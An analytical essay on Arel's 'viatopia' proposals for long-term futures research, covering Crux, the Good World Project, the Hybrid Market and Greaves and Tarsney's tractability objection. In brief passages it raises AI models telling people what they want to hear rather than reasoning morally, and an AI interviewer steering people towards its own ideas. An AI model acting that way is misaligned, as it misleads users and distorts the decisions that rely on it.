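Arel's answer assumes that AI can do this research well, and early enough to affect the decisions that matter. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* offers some encouraging evidence about AI's strategic judgement. It reports that AI models beat people at predicting how new ventures would fare. Csaszar, commenting on the results, said that the experiment was limited to one setting but that what AI can do in strategy appears to have changed.

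However, people find out fairly soon whether a venture has succeeded, whereas nobody can check an answer about population ethics or the far future in the same way. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) identifies this lack of ground truth as the main obstacle to improving language models' conceptual reasoning. It proposes rating arguments instead of conclusions, since people on opposite sides of a philosophical debate often agree about which arguments are important. Models trained this way could be very useful for finding considerations that humans have missed and working out how they interact. It is less clear that they would reach the right conclusions, which the multiplicative model requires, although better arguments should help.

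Moorhouse made a similar point in the April 2026 thread, where he worried that AI systems might learn to produce something that resembles moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear. That error would be especially harmful to Arel's plan. If society relied on the same few models for every consideration, a bias in their training could push many answers in the wrong direction at once. People might not notice, because the answers would agree with one another.

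## Vagueness, tractability and Arel's revisions

No known comment on the EA Forum calls Arel's viatopia posts vague. The criticism is still worth testing, because it is easy to make of a goal that doesn't describe the best society and a series that promises dozens of "concrete" interventions for getting there.

### A goal without an end state

MacAskill deliberately describes viatopia by a set of conditions rather than an end state. The conditions make it vague because they are all matters of degree. He doesn't say how low the risk of catastrophe has to be or how many futures have to stay open, so two people could accept his sketch and still disagree about whether a particular society qualified. Leaving out the end state doesn't by itself make viatopia vague, since a constitution can set out how to pass laws and leave their content open without being vague.

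Arel needs a sharper definition of viatopia than MacAskill does because he wants it to lead to Deep Reflection. In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel warned that policymakers might adopt an approach that comes close but never gets there. He offered no test for recognising such an approach. His signs of progress include more freedom with more cooperation, and more diversity with more social cohesion. He didn't say which should take priority when they conflict.

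He was more open about one such conflict in the revised *Why Viatopia is Important*. People who are free to choose may take a path that closes off better ones, but making them reflect first takes away some of their freedom. Arel called this a central design problem and left it unsolved.

### Three projects from the shortlist

A vague goal does less harm if the projects are specific, and Crux is the most specific of the three considered here. Arel described it as a website where each user can post at most one idea a day, and named Dony Christie as its developer. A post must present a consideration that matters for humanity's survival or long-term future, bears on what people should do, and is not already well known. It must take no more than five minutes to read, and its title must state the idea, so that researchers can skim dozens of posts and open only the unfamiliar ones. Users rate posts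 from 0 to 11, and their votes count more if their early ratings match the community's eventual rating. Arel took the idea for this weighting from the investor Ray Dalio.

The proposal makes clear who would do what, and anyone could count the posts and readers. Its weak point is the rating system, which rewards people for predicting a consensus. If most users never see why an idea is important, anyone who rates it highly loses influence to people who rate it as the majority does. That is a poor fit for a site meant to find ideas that others have missed. The weekly prizes Arel hoped to offer for the best ratings would make this problem worse.

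The Good World Project would have an AI interview people about the future they want and write up each person's vision in a style that person likes. A wiki called Utopedia would break the visions into parts, such as forms of government or technologies, and show which parts depend on others. Researchers would then develop 200 to 300 interventions from the most promising parts. Arel suggested starting with groups such as AI researchers and effective altruists, but did not name anyone to run the project.

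The interviewer would be a manageable first step. Arel recognised the main danger, that it might steer people towards the AI's own ideas. A fairly simple way to check for this is to have several different models interview the same person and see whether the documents agree. The later benefits are much harder to observe. Arel expects a wide choice of well-developed visions to stop leaders from committing to the first one they see, but even a million visions on a wiki would not be evidence that any leader had read one.

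The Hybrid Market is the least developed. It would put a price on every side effect of a transaction, good or bad, however far in the future. Organisations that create value would earn a currency called "happies", and those that do harm would pay penalties. Owners would keep paying rent on their assets, so wealth would gradually move to whoever was creating value. Arel thinks tracing the side effects would probably require artificial general intelligence, or at least very good forecasting AI.

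He also says the market wouldn't need the state to coordinate it, but doesn't explain why a company with harmful products would join a market that penalises it. He compares the idea with carbon markets, which gave emissions a standard measure. Engineers can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a power station emits, but nobody has a comparable unit for extinction risk. Arel says the market will develop proxies. In fairness, he had planned twelve pages on the idea and ran out of time after one.

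The difficulty of recognising success also affects a proposal that Arel costed in hours. This is a research pipeline modelled on Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that looks for promising charity ideas and helps people found them. The pipeline would start with 200 to 300 ideas and end with launch plans for two to four. The stages add up to between 555 and 610 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. To pass, an intervention must raise the likelihood of comprehensive reflection by "X%". Whoever runs the pipeline would fill in the X at the start, but they would then have to estimate how far a new charity changes the odds that humanity examines every crucial consideration. (Arel labelled the plan a very rough draft, and it skips from stage 2 to stage 4.)

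Arel is often specific about what people would do but much less specific about how they would know whether it had worked, which raises the question of tractability.

### Greaves and Tarsney's objection

Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney made the objection in "Minimal and Expansive Longtermism", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They weren't writing about Arel, but their chapter was one of the two he chose to respond to in the competition. In their terms, minimal longtermism supports targeted work against particular technological risks to humanity's survival. Expansive longtermism is the view that nearly all decisions, personal and political, should consider the far future, and it supports broad efforts such as improving values and institutions.

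According to Arel's account of the chapter, the minimal view might call for less than 2% of GDP, while the expansive view could justify more than 50%. Greaves and Tarsney judged the arguments for the expansive view "significantly less robust and significantly more speculative". A targeted intervention has a short causal path, since it directly reduces the chance that some technology will kill everyone. Someone who improves schools, by contrast, has to argue that the effects will still be good in a thousand years.

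Arel agreed that technological risks should come first and accepted most of the chapter's analysis. But he replied that certain broad interventions are more tractable than the chapter suggests, and gave several reasons.

One is better research tools. Arel sees the difficulty as a lack of information, and expects AI to help researchers assess hundreds of interventions and simulate how they might interact. This would probably catch some bad ideas early. But running a simulation thousands of times only shows what its assumptions imply, and Greaves and Tarsney find the assumptions about the far future speculative.

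Shared infrastructure is a stronger answer. If one researcher finds a way of working that raises productivity by 10%, the whole community might produce 10% more, but only if everyone else adopts it. Such tools would also help people who work on extinction risk, so they could be worth building even if Greaves and Tarsney are right about everything else. For the same reason, they don't do much to show that broad interventions work.

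Arel's answer to the political side of the problem is "existential compromise", a deal in which people with very different values all get most of what they want because there is so much to share. He took the idea from Bostrom and Shulman's example of "super-beneficiaries", hypothetical future beings who would get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. If they received 99.99% of all resources and humans kept 0.01%, a utilitarian would consider the outcome 99.99% as good as giving them everything. Ordinary humans might consider it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because 0.01% of the cosmos is still enormous. Arel would similarly reserve part of space for people who want recognisably human lives, and have the use of the rest decided through careful reflection.

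The deal suits people who want enough for themselves and don't mind what happens elsewhere. It is less attractive to people who think it is wrong to create digital minds at all, or who believe one religion should govern every star system. Somebody would also have to enforce the deal against any party that later became strong enough to take everything.

Arel divided the problem of buy-in into two parts: persuading people to reflect before making large changes that are hard to reverse, and getting humanity to act on the results. He thought a viatopia could do both by keeping people well satisfied while gently encouraging moral progress. His evidence that AI companies might help includes the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis signed. Signing is easy, though, and Arel himself raised the possibility that the companies' talk of public benefit is partly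 for show. He also conceded that a country that built a viatopia alone might become uncompetitive, so buy-in would have to be international, which makes it much harder to get.

His remaining argument is what he calls the instrumental commoditization thesis. As AI makes plans easy to carry out, the hard part becomes choosing the right one, so people should work on that choice now. Leaders under pressure may also use whatever designs are already available. If this is true, Arel's work is more important. But Greaves and Tarsney worry that nobody can tell which broad interventions are good, and that choice stays hard even if the thesis is true.

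### What happened to Crux

Crux was built, so it offers a small test of these answers. Arel announced a "soft launch" on 14 January in *If researchers shared their #1 idea daily, we'd navigate existential challenges* (2026). He kept the limit of one post a day, set a maximum of 1,111 words, and promised to write a post himself every day. The announcement doesn't mention the weighted votes or the prizes. It also defines a crux more loosely, as any idea that could significantly improve humanity's course if people understood it and acted on it, without requiring the idea to be little known.

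The Forum post drew one comment, from Yarrow Bouchard, who objected to Arel's description of "crux" as short for "crucial consideration". She quoted Merriam-Webster on the word's history and pointed out that the Forum's own wiki treats the two as related terms, not synonyms. Her comment is the closest to a complaint about vagueness under any of these posts, and she was right about the word. The distinction has some practical importance because many people on the Forum use "crux" for the point that decides a disagreement, and they would post different things from someone looking for the most important idea of the day.

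Arel put the same text on LessWrong, a related forum, where the responses focused more on whether the site would work. One reader found the idea interesting but was "not highly impressed" so far, because many important unfinished ideas don't fit into short statements. Another would have preferred a flexible forum to which users could add a "post of the day" feature, instead of another single-purpose site. The bluntest commenter said nobody wants to read other people's unpolished thoughts, however good, because there is already too much to read. That isn't quite fair to Crux, since Arel had asked people to spend the time they would need to write 3,000 words on refining 500, but the prediction of low demand proved fairly accurate.

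In a later Forum comment about someone else's idea for a wiki, Arel wrote that AI could now make one "quite trivial" to build. He thought the main obstacle was getting people to use it, which he had "struggled with" on Crux Forum.

That experience supports half of the commoditization thesis, since building the site was apparently easier than persuading busy people to change their habits. The argument for shared infrastructure depends on that persuasion, which is neither building a tool nor choosing a goal. Arel had partly foreseen this, because his shortlist called for outreach and training so that AI research tools wouldn't remain niche. One quiet website is weak evidence against his other projects, though. New forums usually struggle because people don't want to write without an audience, while a fellowship can recruit its participants directly.

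### What Arel changed, and why

Arel made some of his revisions after reading MacAskill and others to correct text that an AI had written for him. After MacAskill shared his essays, Arel adopted "viatopia" for what he had been calling Seed Reflection, and kept the older name for a wider class of starting points that could lead to Deep Reflection. He also credits MacAskill with the idea of pursuing the good "de dicto", which means wanting to do whatever is actually good, even if that differs from what one now believes is good.

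Arel's larger change was towards cooperation. His first approach, which he associates with realpolitik, was to influence whichever party gained a decisive strategic advantage. He says MacAskill and Forethought prompted the change, though he still thinks advantage matters in some scenarios. *Viatopia and Buy-In* still reflects the older approach, singling out the US government partly because the US and its allies seemed likely to gain such an advantage first.

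The October essays also replaced Optimal Reflection with Deep Reflection, without explaining why. The new definition is more informative because it specifies what the process must examine, while the old one required only the best feasible process. It is also more demanding, because people who set out to examine all crucial considerations could not know whether they had found them all.

Arel had made these changes by 21 October, so they don't account for the differences between that day's versions and the ones he posted on 31 October, which he explained in a note on the revised essays. The series was his first experiment with using Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic AI model, as a ghostwriter. He wrote the original in three days, and the version he submitted contained obvious errors as well as subtle ones that he was "quite embarrassed of". He said that most of the ideas were his own and that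 Claude sometimes expressed them very well. But it often called something the best or most important without good evidence, and it could misconstrue an idea in a way that sounded logical.

He didn't list the errors. A comparison of the two versions turns up changes of both kinds.

| Subject | 21 October | 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| The commoditization thesis | "Perhaps the most important consideration" | "One important consideration" |
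| Example of a shared research method | Could double the community's output | Could raise it by 10% |
| Having many viatopia designs ready, so that leaders stop to compare them | The core of MacAskill's "bootstrapping to viatopia" | Arel's own "diversity mechanism" |
| Anthony Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human" | A case for letting human values evolve slowly | Mainly a case for keeping AI controllable |

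The last two corrections matter more than the others because the first version had credited people with arguments that weren't theirs. According to the revised essay, MacAskill's bootstrapping works because people who deliberate find new considerations, which give them a reason to keep deliberating, as when a global constitutional convention repeatedly extends its deadline. Arel now presents having dozens of rival designs ready beforehand as a separate addition to MacAskill's idea.

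The first versions had no comments, so no reader prompted these revisions in public. The revised shortlist still has a word or phrase missing from one instruction, which reads "Start with a, and then narrow down".

The episode is a little awkward for Arel, who wants AI to take over much of the research on humanity's strategy. Models have improved a great deal since Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so its particular mistakes are weak evidence about current models. But Arel could spot them because he already knew what he meant to say, and researchers who ask an AI about the far future won't have that advantage.

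### The unfinished essays and the 2026 posts

Arel's long essay on Deep Reflection had reached 35,000 words by October 2025, when he described his research as nearing its final phases. In May 2026 he still called the essay "yet-to-be-published". On 23 September 2026, his list of posts included neither that essay nor the two he had promised on the Hybrid Market and on raising children. This is relevant to the charge of vagueness because Arel meant to provide much of the detail in these three essays.

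None of the seven posts Arel published on the Forum between January and September 2026 has "viatopia" in its title. One of them, *Launching: The "Human-AI Symbiosis Movement"*, shares its name with an item on the shortlist, but it probably shouldn't count as progress because he posted it on April Fools' Day. He had announced an "Effective Sperm and Egg Bank" on the same date a year earlier.

In the title of a more relevant post, from 29 August, Arel worries that some international agreements "may lead to permanent dictatorships". Ten months earlier he had argued that a viatopia would probably need new forms of international governance, so he now has to explain how to design those without creating the same danger.

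The seven posts had five comments between them. Two are on the most recent post, *Questions for the "New Enlightenment" in the Age of AGI*, which was posted on 11 September and had 8 karma twelve days later. It isn't clear from the count whether anyone raised an objection, or whether Arel wrote one of the two.

The fellowship seems to be the part of the shortlist that is progressing. In the 2025 version, each group would spend 16 weeks studying better futures work and learning to use AI for research, and every fellow would devise and evaluate 100 to 200 interventions. In a later comment to the founder of a new space governance organisation, Arel wrote that he was designing a "flourishing futures fellowship". He was putting together its space module that day and planned to ask the founder for feedback on the curriculum. By 23 September he had not announced an opening date on the Forum.
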